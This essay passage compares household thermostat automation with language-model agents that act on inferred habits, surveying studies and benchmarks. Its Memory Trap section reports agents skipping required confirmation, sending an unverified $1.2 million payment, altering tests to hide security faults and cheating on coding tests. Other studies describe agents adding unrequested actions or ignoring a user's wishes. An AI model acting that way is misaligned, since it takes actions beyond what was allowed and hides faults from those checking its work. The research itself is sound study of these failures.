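Better sensing might have helped with some of these problems. A sensor that could tell when the first girl was asleep would have spared her mother the wait. But better sensing would not have settled her parents' disagreement about hot water, because both of their preferences were steady and easy to predict. Her father, the engineer, limited the heater to 42°C because he thought it wasteful to heat water and then mix it with cold. His wife found the water cold and raised the setting to 50°C in winter, but he kept turning it back down. She eventually gave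 in and got used to adjusting the heater before each shower.

Some residents could not adjust the settings that affected them. One woman had to use her husband's phone to change the air-conditioning schedule. In another home, a man sometimes disabled a wall control so that his wife could not turn on the lights by voice in the morning. She thought the voice assistant was broken. An explanation of how the assistant recognized speech would not have helped her, because the lights failed to respond only when her husband had disabled the control.

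He told the researchers that the best way to deal with household energy was "no communication", because the devices could handle it. Several other fathers hoped automation would save them from repeated discussions. It can, but the disagreement may remain. One mother asked, "When everyone wants to control the same device, who should it listen to?" She thought a family first had to agree on matters such as what temperature was comfortable and whether children could choose it in their own rooms.

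Most of these systems followed timetables and commands that a parent had entered, so they are weak evidence about learned schedules. They do show that people can lose control to an automatic system that makes no inferences. The families' experiences cannot show how common such conflicts are in other households, especially since all the families had young children and had bought a smart device.

Tenants and guests are less able to negotiate changes to the system. A tenant may live with devices that the landlord chose and still controls. A guest in a short-term rental may find the thermostat locked, and will probably leave before the system learns anything about them.

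### When the change serves someone outside the home

Companies can also change a household's settings remotely, as Nest did with Seasonal Savings, a feature that gradually adjusted thermostat schedules. Nest Labs tested it in March 2013 on 454 thermostats belonging to volunteers who tried out new features.

The software made the changes over two to three weeks. It lowered the nighttime temperature first and by the most, then made smaller cuts for the hours when people were home and awake. Scheduled temperatures ended up about 1.5°F lower on average. The drop was 1.74°F in homes where nobody interfered while a setpoint was changing and 0.97°F in homes where somebody did.

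Seasonal Savings chose the cuts based on what the thermostat had learned about each customer's preferred temperatures and hours at home. The company needed a good estimate of people's preferences to work out how far it could depart from them.

Most of the customers seemed content. Of the 454 thermostats, 368 completed the program, and most of the rest dropped out because their owners switched from heating to cooling. Only 22 owners stopped it deliberately, and 20 of those kept the schedule they had at that point. In a survey afterward, 80% said they had kept the new schedule, 86% had felt in control throughout, and 9% found it less comfortable. These figures probably overstate satisfaction a little, because Nest surveyed only the people who had completed the program and about half of them replied. Partners and children may not have known that the schedule was changing. The largest cuts also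 came at night, when people were least likely to notice.

Electric utilities use thermostats to reduce demand at peak times. On a hot afternoon, the utility or a contractor sends a signal that raises the cooling setpoint by a few degrees for a few hours. Customers enroll for a payment or a discount and can usually override the change. Unlike Seasonal Savings, these programs need to affect many homes at once, often when people most want cooling.

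Some customers have been surprised by what they had agreed to. In June 2021, Texans complained that their homes had grown hot after someone else raised their thermostat settings. They had joined a program that allowed this and entered them in a prize draw. The company running it replied that all participants had accepted the terms and could opt out of any adjustment. In August 2022, Xcel Energy in Colorado locked about 22,000 customers out of their thermostats for several hours during what it called an energy emergency. They had received a $100 credit for enrolling in the program, which Xcel said was voluntary. But customers who had been able to override earlier adjustments had little reason to expect that they couldn't override this one.

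### A wrong guess or a different goal

A person can lose control of a thermostat and come home to a house that is too hot, either because the system has wrongly inferred what they want or because it is serving somebody else's goal.

| Case | Was the estimate of what people wanted wrong? | Whose goal did the system serve? | Would better prediction help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Nest learns a visiting daughter's temperature as routine | Yes | The household's | Yes |
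| An air conditioner turns off before a child is asleep | Yes, about her bedtime | Her father's, to save energy | Partly |
| A husband limits the hot water to 42°C | No, he knew his wife wanted it hotter | His | No |
| Seasonal Savings lowers a learned temperature | Not necessarily | Energy saving, which the customer may share | No |
| A utility raises the temperature on a hot afternoon | Not necessarily | The utility's, to reduce peak demand | No |

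Where the goals differ, better prediction can make things worse for the person affected. Suppose a company wants to save as much energy as it can without prompting customers to turn the dial. The more accurately it can estimate how much cold a customer will tolerate, the closer it can bring the temperature to the point at which the customer would object. The customer would still rarely override the setting, and the company could report that hardly anyone had complained.

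People may accept another party's goal if they know about it and can limit how much it affects them. The thermostat owners in the Ontario trial, who set such a limit beforehand, rarely overrode the software. But each owner's choice applied to everyone in the home. For example, one partner might enroll and get the discount while the other, who works from home, has to spend the day in a hotter house.

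Hong and colleagues suggest that family systems should show whose comfort a cooling rule serves and who last changed a setting, and that default settings should expire unless people renew them. They have not tested these ideas. The woman with the disabled wall control would at least have learned from a label that nothing was broken, though her husband would probably have had to agree to install it.

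## Language-model agents in the home

The Californian whose pregnant daughter came to stay could turn the temperature down, but he could not tell his thermostat why. He could explain the reason to an agent built on a language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. If he said, "We have a guest until Friday, and she dislikes the heat," the agent could lower the setpoint, restore the old one on Friday, and leave the visit out of its record of the household's routine, though he would still have to remember to mention the guest. The button that Yang and Newman proposed for marking exceptions would have recorded only that the change was temporary.

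Such an agent can also combine more kinds of information. *SMH-Bench* (2026), a test of home agents, gives the example of someone who feels chilly and wants the heating in "the rooms I usually use" set to last night's temperature. To comply, the agent needs the current readings, the earlier conversation, and a record of where the person spends time. The person gives a command but never lists the rooms, so carrying it out depends on an inferred habit.

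A language model can write a trigger-action rule from a description and explain the rule in ordinary words. This could help people like those in Zhang and colleagues' simulator study, who often misread rules that software had suggested. However, the model also generates the explanation, so the explanation may not match the rule that the software installs.

### One request, step by step

*Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes IoTGPT, a research agent that controls devices through SmartThings, Samsung's smart-home platform. Before anyone makes a request, IoTGPT has a log of past device commands, which a language model summarizes in a table of preferences for temperature, brightness, humidity, noise, air quality and security. IoTGPT keeps separate tables for activities such as sleeping and exercising. For example, the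 table for sleeping might list the preferred temperature as "low".

Suppose the user then says, "Make the bedroom ready for sleep."

1. IoTGPT searches its memory for a similar request. If it finds one, it can reuse the stored steps.
2. Otherwise, the model gets a list of the connected devices and breaks the request into smaller tasks, such as adjusting the air conditioner, setting the humidifier and dimming the light.
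3. For each task, the model looks up the relevant SmartThings documentation and writes commands with blanks in them: turn on the air conditioner, set its mode to ___, set its temperature to ___.
4. It fills in the blanks from the sleeping preferences, here "cooling" and 20°C. If it has no preferences for sleeping, it uses the user's general ones or a cautious default.
5. The software tries the commands in a simulated copy of the home and asks the model to fix any that fail.
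6. The user reviews the result and can change it. IoTGPT then sends the commands to the devices and stores any corrections for next time.

The simulated home can catch a command that a device can't carry out, such as setting the air conditioner to a mode it doesn't have, but it can't catch a wrong inference about what the owner wants. If a guest ran the air conditioner every night for a week, the agent might infer from the log that the owner likes to sleep in a cold room. Setting the air conditioner to 20°C would still be a valid command, so only the owner's review could catch the mistake.

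IoTGPT may also add actions to a request based on inferred preferences. If the log suggests that somebody cares about security, it may lock the windows when asked to get the bedroom ready. Yu and colleagues found extra commands in 8% to 22% of test tasks when IoTGPT started with an empty memory. For instance, when it was asked to save energy while nobody was home, it also locked the door. They consider many of these additions potentially useful, and some users would agree. But more capable models added more of them, so a better model may take more actions that nobody requested.

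### An hour with the agent

Yu and colleagues tested IoTGPT on 15 people aged 24 to 32, in sessions of 60 to 80 minutes. They first compared it with two earlier research agents, SAGE and Sasha. SAGE plans every request from scratch and learns preferences for particular devices, while Sasha handles the whole instruction in one pass. Each agent carried out eight requests, such as "Help me cool off", and then repeated them after the researchers had changed the devices, for example by replacing the air conditioner and thermostat with a fan, and the door lock with a camera.

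Participants rated the results from 1 to 7:

| Agent | Right devices, first home | Right devices, changed home | Right settings, first home | Right settings, changed home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoTGPT | 6.28 | 5.63 | 6.02 | 5.57 |
| SAGE | 3.52 | 3.72 | 3.04 | 3.18 |
| Sasha | 2.44 | 1.93 | 2.20 | 1.93 |

IoTGPT's ratings fell slightly when the devices changed but stayed well above the others'. It had stored the user's preference as a cool room, rather than as an air-conditioner setting, so it could apply the preference to the fan. A mistake about how cold someone likes to sleep would also carry over to other devices.

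Because the researchers in this study could not collect weeks of data from each participant, they had a language model generate 100 random device interactions and explained the resulting preferences to the participants. The participants thought IoTGPT followed these preferences, but their ratings do not show that it could work out what they themselves wanted at home.

In a second study, the same people set up three automations with IoTGPT, SAGE and the SmartThings app. The easiest turned on a light when the refrigerator opened. The others prepared the house for a movie and the bedroom for sleep. IoTGPT produced correct commands every time, but SAGE failed all the movie and sleep tasks because it treated them as commands to carry out immediately.

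People found IoTGPT easier to use than the app, and one said they would have to think hard about what "like a movie theater" meant. For the bedroom, IoTGPT was significantly faster than the app even with an empty memory. When the researchers loaded its memory with 97 earlier tasks, its time fell by about another 70%. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because the researchers started timing them only after a participant submitted a request, while the app's time included all the work of setting up the rule.

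One participant asked for a safeguard after an agent, apparently SAGE, suddenly raised the television's volume to 100. Yu and colleagues suggest that software could cap the volume at, say, 50. In their prototype, the user has to catch unsafe commands during the review. That may work for an hour in a laboratory, but people can approve things without reading them closely, as Liz did with her ThermoCoach schedule.

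A cap would not resolve a conflict between two correct preferences either. IoTGPT turns on the air conditioner for someone who likes a cool, quiet room because it has no information about the air conditioner's noise.

### Tests in simulated homes

*SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 language models in a simulated home where devices gradually change the temperature, light, humidity and air quality. Half of the 600 tasks were impossible, for example because the device did not exist, and the agent had to recognize and explain this. Some requests left the goal unstated. For example, if the user said the living room felt sticky, the agent had to reduce the humidity.

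These are the success rates of three models on tasks that were possible:

| Model | Direct commands | Unstated goals | Acting at a set time | Making two devices finish together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 86% | 80% | 60% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 60% | 44% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 44% | 50% | 34% |

GPT-4.1 scored 44% on these requests. Seo and colleagues attributed 71% of its failures to operating devices incorrectly and only 11% to misreading the goal. It often told lights to change over two or three seconds, but the simulator checked them immediately. Delaying the check by three seconds raised its score to 62%. GPT-5.1 did better but took an average of 109 seconds on the unstated goals, a long wait for someone in an uncomfortable room.

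Scheduled commands are harder to correct than direct ones. When a direct command fails, the simulator returns an error, which the models often used to try again. When an agent schedules a command, the simulator confirms only that it has stored the schedule, and the agent gets no message if the command later fails. When the simulator did report these failures at once in an experiment, GPT-4.1 recovered from between 55% and 67% of them. An owner who is asleep when a scheduled command fails can't report the failure to the agent.

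*SMH-Bench* covers newer models and larger homes, with up to 135 devices. Researchers from the Chinese appliance maker Midea and four universities gave 13 models 1,100 tasks. These are the scores for five models that had to look up the state of the home before acting:

| Model | Simple commands | Ambiguous requests | Remembered preferences | Automations | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 92.0% | 86.0% | 64.0% | 85.2% |
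| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 91.3% | 80.0% | 68.7% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.0% | 84.7% | 74.0% | 49.3% | 79.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 87.3% | 85.3% | 74.0% | 64.0% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 69.3% | 72.0% | 57.0% | 21.3% | 56.5% |

All of these models are older than the best ones available in December 2026, so their scores probably understate what a current agent can do. They already handled ambiguous requests much better than automations. In the case of the guest who stays until Friday, an agent could therefore correctly interpret why the temperature was changed and still fail to restore the old setting on time.

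Some failures on ambiguous requests came from misjudging when to ask. In a version of the test where the models received a full description of the home and had to answer at once, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted 46 times when it should have asked a question and asked 14 times when it should have acted. GPT-5.4 made the opposite error more often, acting 25 times when it should have asked and asking 60 times when it should have acted. Claude scored 61.3% on ambiguous requests in this version, compared with 91.3% when it could look things up. An agent can sometimes resolve an ambiguity by checking which devices are on instead of asking the user.

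In one memory task, the user says, "Time to sleep." The agent has a stored note that at bedtime this user wants an air conditioner set to 50% humidity, with its indicator light off and sleep mode on. The agent passes if the air conditioner ends up in that state. The note is correct by design, so the task tests whether the agent can find and apply a preference rather than infer one.

### Storing, ignoring and deleting a preference

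*Trust Your Memory* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also from Midea, comes closer to addressing the problem of exceptions. It introduces MemHome, a benchmark built from users' conversations with a real home assistant. A model has to decide whether a request calls for using a stored preference, adding or deleting one, or leaving memory alone, as with ordinary commands and information that the assistant should not store.

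| Model | Using a preference | Adding or deleting one | Leaving memory alone | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.7% | 82.8% | 73.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5 | 70.0% | 79.3% | 73.6% | 73.3% |
| Guo and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model | 74.6% | 75.9% | 67.9% | 74.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 61.4% | 75.0% | 71.7% | 66.8% |

The two best general models made mistakes in about a quarter of the cases where they should have left things alone. There were only 53 such cases, so the true error rate could be noticeably higher or lower, and both models are old by the standards of late 2026. These errors could lead an agent to treat a one-off remark as a lasting preference or apply an old preference where it doesn't belong. The benchmark doesn't score deletions separately, so it can't show how often a request to "forget that" works.

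In a related test, conversations lasted 11 days on average, and preferences changed during that time. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.3% and GPT-5 scored 64.2%. Guo and colleagues list their own model's score as 53.3% in their results table but 78.0% in their text.

In training, that model earned the full reward only if the device, the settings, the logic of the command and the decision about memory were all correct. A command sent to the wrong room is useless even if everything else about it is right. In a month-long live trial covering millions of requests, the method raised the assistant's task completion rate by 1.34%. This is rare evidence from real homes, but the improvement is small, and the trial did not examine what users thought the assistant had learned about them.

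### What Google and Amazon had released

Google's Gemini for Home is an agent that runs on the company's speakers, displays, doorbells and cameras. It launched in early access in October 2025, according to Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations*. In *Gemini for Home*, Google gives the examples of a user asking the agent to turn off all the lights except those in the office, and of a user upstairs saying they are about to cook, after which the agent turns on the lights by the stove downstairs.

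Most of Google Home's features leave decisions to the user. Google explains that with "Help me create", a user describes an automation in the app and Gemini builds it. Users can also set up automations that start when a camera detects something specific. Kellen (2026) reports in *Google Home Rolls Out Huge Fall 2026 Update* that when a heat pump or air conditioner is failing, Google Home only notifies the owner.

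In July 2026, Google added suggested automations to the Google Home app. Android Authority's *Google Home throws smart home newbies a bone with 'suggested automations'* (2026) describes them as prebuilt, and Google says users choose one, customize it and save it. Tom's Guide's *I just found 7 hidden Google Home features powered by AI* describes a suggestions tab that analyzes people's habits. Google's release notes, reproduced by Droid Life (2026), mention only ready-made automations for common tasks. In both accounts, the user can decline the suggestions.

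Google's clearest example of acting on inferred habits is still the Nest thermostat's Smart Schedule when set to Automatic. Amazon's Hunches can also act without asking, but Amazon announced that option before Alexa+, its language-model assistant. The announcement is therefore poor evidence of what Alexa+ does without being asked or how customers can delete what it has learned.

Nest owners can edit a learned schedule or erase the preferences behind it. The Google Home app lists saved scheduled automations in its Automations tab, but the list does not necessarily show the habits that led to a suggestion. If the app inferred that somebody turns off the lights at ten, rejecting the suggested automation might not delete that inference.

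The person looking through the list of automations may not have written all of them. *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands, faster timers* (Keverenge, 2026) describes an early-access feature that lets people's own software agents create and change automations in Google Home. Other residents are affected too, because one opt-in covers all eligible devices, including those added later, and everyone in the home can use the features, according to Google's *Get started with Gemini for Home features*.

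### Failed commands and wrong habits

Most of the problems Google fixed in the autumn of 2026 were failures to carry out what people had just asked for. Diaz (2026), in *Gemini acting funny?*, reported that a major update in late October dealt with confused voice commands, silent alarms and other faults in Gemini for Home. Google's first November update made complex commands more reliable and timers faster, and fixed rare cases in which a sleep timer was never set. Gemini could also now ask which device someone meant when several matched.

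Later that month, Google finished speeding up common commands for early-access users, as Keverenge (2026) reported in *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats*. It also fixed a fault that made Gemini lose the context of a conversation. If someone turned off the living-room lights and then asked for them back on, Gemini might have failed to identify which lights they meant. This was a failure to interpret a request and did not involve a wrongly inferred habit.

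People quickly notice faults in the response to a spoken command because they are waiting for it. An agent that has learned the wrong bedtime may turn off the right lights promptly every night, and a visitor may assume the owner chose that time. The shortage of complaints about wrongly inferred habits is therefore weak evidence that Gemini infers habits well, especially since most of its features don't act on them.

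Language-model agents are inherently somewhat unpredictable. According to 9to5Google, Google warned early-access users that Gemini is "non-deterministic", meaning that it does not simply follow a script. Edwards and Grinter thought people could live with a home's mistakes if they knew what it would do under a given condition. Knowing this is harder when the same words can lead to different actions. Reusing stored commands, as IoTGPT does, can make an agent more consistent, but the agent would also keep repeating a wrong preference.

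Researchers have not yet followed households with language-model agents for long enough to find out whether people would keep reading what the agent proposes, or notice when it had learned something wrong. Some of the Nest's problems became apparent only after months. Yu and colleagues, whose participants used IoTGPT for about an hour, call for research on how trust and reliance develop over longer periods. Midea's trial lasted a month, but its main measure was whether the assistant completed tasks, so a command that carried out a wrongly inferred habit could have counted as a success.

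## Which findings apply to software agents that act on inferred habits

A finding about thermostats applies to a software agent if the agent shares the mechanism that produced it. Auto-Away sometimes came on while people were at home because a single motion sensor could not detect them. An agent that sorts email has no motion sensor, so it can't fail in that way. But the Nest learned a temperature set for a pregnant visitor as routine because it stored what her family did, but not why they did it or how long the change should last. An agent that stores people's behavior in the same way can make the same mistake with a calendar.

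This test shows whether a failure can happen, but not how often or how much harm it would do. Mozer's lighting controller was easy to live with partly because the occupant could correct a mistake with a switch, and the controller's next decision undid the mistake. Agents that handle mail, calendars, files and purchases meet those conditions for only some of their actions. A user can move a misfiled document back to its folder, but can't recall an email that the recipient has already read.

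### Exceptions that become standing rules

Many language-model agents write themselves notes, which the software loads the next time the agent runs. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to an exception when an agent writes it down. They gave agents 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an out-of-date to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, a scripted user told it not to keep asking. The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note. The researchers loaded this note into a new session with a far more serious task, such as a payment, where checking the files would reveal a reason to ask the user first.

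The user had waived confirmation for only one chore, but 69% to 94% of the notes, depending on the model, contained a rule for future sessions. Of 599 notes, 93% were broader than the instruction. Without a note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped the necessary check less than 1% of the time. With a note, Sonnet skipped it in 66% to 81% of cases and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. In one example, an agent sent a $1.2 million payment run to an account that nobody had verified.

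Liang and colleagues describe the error as a lost condition. The agent should remember "act without asking, during a clean-up", but it keeps only "act without asking", so it skips the check everywhere instead of only during clean-ups. The Nest also lost a condition when it stored the visitor's temperature setting without "until she leaves".

In that experiment the user gave an instruction, but in another of the team's experiments nobody expressed a preference, which makes it closer to an inferred habit. Agents repaired outdated software tests, which are short programs that check whether other code works. Changing the test was the right repair each time. Later the agents were given a correct test that had caught a real security fault. With notes from ten earlier repairs, three of the models altered the test to hide the fault in 77% to 80% of the security cases, compared with at most 15% without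 memory. Across a wider set of faults, notes from a single earlier repair were enough for Sonnet 4.6 to hide about half of them. By comparison, after its first week the Nest needed two similar adjustments before it changed a schedule.

Replacing the agent's own note with a full transcript of the earlier session partly solved the problem. Claude Sonnet 5 hid 82% of the faults with notes and 1% with transcripts. But Sonnet 4.6 still hid 45% with transcripts, so an agent can apply a memory too widely even when it has the original context.

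The researchers wrote the serious tasks to expose harm and mostly tested one company's models, so their percentages do not estimate how often such harm occurs in ordinary use. But the results are strong evidence that the notes caused the unsafe behavior, because the same models behaved safely on the same tasks without them.

### Habits that have ended

Agents can also miss the end of a routine. In *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a benchmark built from a million records of what people did online, people kept returning to the same interest in 77% of the preference histories. An agent that assumes habits last will therefore usually be right, which makes the exceptions easy to overlook. When a short-term preference had expired, the best system tested still relied on it about a quarter of the time.

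People rarely announce that a habit is over. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, give the example of a user who tells an assistant about cycling to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The user never says that the cycling has stopped, but a commuting plan that includes a bicycle would now be absurd. The team built 400 such cases. In some, the new remark concerned the same fact as the old one, such as where the user lives. In others, as with the leg, it changed something else that made the old fact untrue. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored as follows:

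| Task | Same fact changed | Another fact changed |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether the old information still holds | 92% | 69% |
| Use the new information in an ordinary request | 71% | 55% |
| Reject a request that assumes the old information | 30% | 14% |

When asked directly, the model often identified a habit as outdated, but then acted on it anyway. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes the same failure, in which an old memory affects the agent's answer even though the agent has identified the newer one.

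Chao and colleagues also built a prototype that decides, whenever new information arrives, whether each related memory is still true. It raised the overall score of a much weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, from 9% to 68%, higher than Gemini's 55%. Most of the gain came from recognizing outdated information and rejecting false assumptions. On ordinary requests, where acting on a wrong habit would cause the harm, the prototype scored only 32% and 43%. The best models of late 2026 are newer than any in this test and may do better.

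### When nobody objects

Nest's 2014 software counted an untouched dial as a sign of satisfaction. This finding applies to a language-model agent only if its designers choose to treat an uncorrected action the same way. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, an early assistant at Microsoft that read a person's email and offered to open the calendar when a message seemed to propose a meeting. If the person did not answer, LookOut apologized and disappeared, because its designers took silence to mean that the person was busy, not satisfied.

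There is little direct evidence that current agents learn from silence. The closest comes from *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), which describes research on a feedback loop. Agents mention or presuppose something about the user, and the user's reply strengthens the stored profile. For example, an agent might write "since you prefer morning flights" above a list of flights. A user who picks one without disputing the remark seems to have confirmed that preference.

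A calculation shows how much an agent can go wrong by reading silence as approval. Suppose there is a 70% chance that someone wants their newsletters archived each morning, and that they never reverse an action they wanted. If they reverse an unwanted one with probability *r*, then after *n* mornings of silence:

chance it is wanted = 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − r)ⁿ)

If the agent's designers assume that people reverse 90% of unwanted actions, five mornings without a reversal raise the estimated probability that the person wants the action from 70% to above 99.99%. If people actually reverse only 20%, the correct figure is 88%. If the person never opens the archive, the lack of reversals is not evidence, and the estimate should stay at 70%.

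People probably correct a smaller share of automation mistakes in office work than in heating. A cold room bothers the people in it until somebody turns the dial, but the recipient of a message that never reached the inbox may never learn that it existed.

### Readable notes and unpredictable actions

Nest owners could see their learned schedule, but many could not work out how the thermostat made its decisions. Reading an agent's notes is also a poor way to predict what it will do, even though they are in ordinary language and anyone can read them. When Liang and colleagues rated how broad each note was, the ratings did not consistently match how often the agent went on to act unsafely.

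*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested whether models can tell when a preference applies. Each of its 1,227 pairs of situations has the same stored preference and the same request, but the preference should guide the answer in only one of the two. In one pair, a coffee lover who accepts only hand-poured coffee asks what to buy at a market stall. In the first version they have plenty of credit, and in the second they can afford only the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 correctly recommended the hand-poured coffee in the first version, but in the second it told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later.

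All eight models tested, including GPT-6 Astra, often made this kind of mistake. They applied the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs and answered both appropriately in only 4% to 18%. These figures may somewhat understate the models' performance. Another AI model graded the answers, and Lu and colleagues excluded any answer that offered one option for each circumstance, which a real user might have found helpful.

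The models did better when they could choose among four prepared replies. In the coffee example, Opus 5 picked the cheap coffee from the list but then recommended against it in its own words. Among the pairs that a model got right by choosing, it still applied the preference in both situations at least 72% of the time when it wrote its own answers. A user who asks an agent how it would handle a case may therefore get a sensible reply that does not predict what the agent will do.

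Agents also fail to use preferences they have stored correctly. In *Know It, Act on It* (2026), an agent learns of a peanut allergy while polishing an email, and in a later session recommends pad thai with crushed peanuts. The best systems in that study acted suitably on no more than two-thirds of the preferences they remembered. The thermostat finding therefore applies to agents in a different form. Nest owners could not find out why the device acted as it did, while an agent's user can read the stored preference and still not know whether the agent will ignore it, apply it properly, or apply it where it doesn't belong.

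### Trust that outlasts checking

Within about a year, most of the Nest owners in the Michigan follow-up had stopped looking at their schedules, and some were wrong about what their thermostats were doing. This happened because the failures caused no discomfort, and checking took effort and usually turned up nothing. Both conditions also hold for agents that work in the background, so the finding should carry over to them, but no published study has yet followed agents' users long enough to confirm it, and recent research mostly records first impressions.

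*ProAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that runs on smart glasses and a phone. Motion, sound and location sensors stay on and help determine when to use the camera, which drains the battery faster. A model then infers what the wearer might need and can look up a bus time or compare prices without being asked. Twenty people, aged 24 on average, recorded parts of their daily lives and then rated the help that ProAgent produced from those recordings. Of the twenty, 85% were satisfied and said they would use it every day, and 75% found the help useful.

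Some participants complained about assistance that appeared merely because something relevant was in view, such as a subway advertisement while they were looking at their phones. These complaints were about systems included for comparison, but ProAgent made similar mistakes. It compared prices for cheap everyday goods when the person wanted this only for expensive ones, and it offered bus times at stops the person rarely used. When people could object aloud, ProAgent learned from their comments and made fewer such errors.

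The ratings show that people like the idea and the early results. The Californian whose daughter came to stay was also pleased with his Nest at first. Ninety percent of ProAgent's participants had never used a proactive assistant before, so they had not had time to stop paying attention to one.

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) studied how trust changes after a mistake. The researchers argue that an agent acting without a request must do useful work correctly, do it when it doesn't compete with the user's own work, and keep the user's trust, which includes asking first when the user wants to be asked. To test all three requirements, they built Proactivity-Gym, a simulation with ten stories, each lasting seven to ten days, in which a simulated user reacts to what the agent does.

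The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 65 out of 100 for useful work. It scheduled work properly 52% of the time and matched the user's wishes about whether to ask or act equally often. Every other model scheduled work properly less than 20% of the time. AI judges still gave the leading agents high marks for trustworthiness, apparently because the work was good. A company that relied on such judges could miss failures in scheduling and in deciding whether to ask or act.

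The human study suggests that people would be less forgiving. Thirty students and professionals familiar with language models read scenarios, including four week-long logs of an agent at work. In one, a user tells an agent to always get confirmation before adding review sessions to a calendar. On the fourth day the agent adds a session without asking. The time is free and nothing goes wrong. When an agent went from respecting the user's wishes to ignoring them like this, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale, and it rose by only 1.27 when the agent began respecting them again. In the log where the agent behaved well, then badly, then well again, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43.

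These participants were judging an imaginary user's experience, and they could see every misstep in the log. People with real agents would first have to notice the calendar entry. The result is therefore consistent with what happened with the Nest, where the man who caught Auto-Away letting his house heat up also lost trust at once and turned the feature off. People seem to react strongly to an agent's errors, but almost only when they notice them, so their trust is a poor measure of how well the agent is working.

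### Whose habit it is

The Nest mixed the adjustments of everyone in a home because its dial could not detect who was turning it. An agent with one user and one account does not have this problem, but the problem returns when a couple shares a shopping account, several assistants manage one executive's calendar, or a company pools what its agents have learned.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of pooling memory across users in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*. They separated memory of how to do a task from memory of what a particular person likes. For example, a procedure for writing code may be useful to everyone in an office, while one programmer's way of naming files is not. They compared agents that shared only procedures with agents that also saw other users' preferences, labelled with their source.

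| Average over four models | Travel, delivery and shopping tasks | Coding instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing shared | 22.4 | 67.3 |
| Procedures shared | 24.2 | 68.6 |
| Procedures and preferences shared | 22.8 | 64.4 |

Both columns are scores out of 100. Sharing procedures helped a little. Adding other people's preferences canceled most of that gain on everyday tasks and made coding scores lower than sharing nothing did, even though the agents could see whose preferences they were. The differences are small, and on a few other measures the agents that saw everything did best.

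Keeping each person's preferences separate would prevent an agent from averaging two people's preferences into a set that matches neither person. It would not settle a disagreement between them, such as the Taiwanese couple's over hot water.

### The case against the comparison

A skeptic could accept all this evidence and still think that thermostats are a poor guide to how software agents will perform. The Nest had a dial, a clock and a motion sensor, while an agent can read an email from the user's daughter about her visit, ask how long she is staying, and explain what it plans to do. On this view, the failures described so far are faults in early memory software that better models will fix.

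Some of the evidence supports the skeptic. The agents in *The Memory Trap* almost always checked before a serious action when they had no misleading note, so they were capable of checking. When Lu and colleagues told models that a true preference might not apply, Opus 5's wrong choices among prepared replies fell from 11.5% to 3.6%. Liang and colleagues also gave agents coding tests that they could pass only by cheating. Notes from earlier repairs barely affected the strongest model, Claude Fable 5, which cheated 18% of the time without them and 19% with them.

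However, more capable models did not reliably avoid the problem. In the same experiment, notes raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, a much larger increase than for the older Opus 4.7. Notes also misled Fable 5, which found flaws in 54% of sound arguments after a user had asked for tougher criticism, compared with at most 4% before.

An agent that can ask questions may also fail to ask them at the right time. *KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested phone agents that had to infer a simulated user's habits from a log of past actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model in the test, completed 94% of the easier tasks with explicit instructions but only 44% of vague requests such as ordering lunch. It asked an average of 0.4 questions per vague request, and two-thirds of its failures came from asking too little. Another model asked roughly twice as many questions but did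 worse because it made less use of the answers.

Other tasks in the same test gave the agent no request, and it had to decide whether to act, propose something or do nothing. In 60% of Sonnet's failures on these tasks, it intervened when it should have left things alone. In another 20%, it did nothing when it should have helped.

Better models will probably improve on these figures, but some intentions leave no record for a model to use. Suppose someone has accepted a colleague's invitation to lunch every Thursday for two months, and an agent now accepts for them. This week the person has decided to decline because they need time to think about a job offer they have mentioned to nobody. Their mail, calendar and files look the same as in any other week. As with the four-day guest, any system that relies on the record must respond the same way to two situations that leave the same record.

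A software agent has more context than the Nest, so such cases are rarer. When one does occur, an explanation does not help, because the agent can only report that it followed the usual pattern. Asking the user first would help, but the agent has no sign that this Thursday is unusual, so it would have to ask every week. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

### When to act and when to ask

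Horvitz treated the choice of whether to act as a problem in decision theory. His LookOut system estimated the probability that a person wanted its help, using a text classifier trained on about 1,000 emails, half of them about scheduling. Based on that probability and the benefits and drawbacks of each option, it did nothing, asked the person, or went ahead.

A simple version of the rule needs four numbers. Let *p* be the probability that the person wants the action, *b* the benefit if they do, *c* the cost if they don't, and *q* the cost of interrupting them with a question. Assume that they always answer correctly, and that doing nothing is worth zero. The expected values are:

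act = p × b − (1 − p) × c

ask = p × b − q

The benefit appears in both lines, because an agent that asks still performs the action whenever the person says yes. Asking beats doing nothing when p × b is greater than q, or:

p > q / b

Acting beats asking when the expected cost of a mistake, (1 − p) × c, is less than the cost of the question:

p > 1 − q / c

Take a benefit of 1 and a question that costs a tenth of that. The costs of mistakes in this table are illustrative:

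| Action | Cost of a mistake | Do nothing | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
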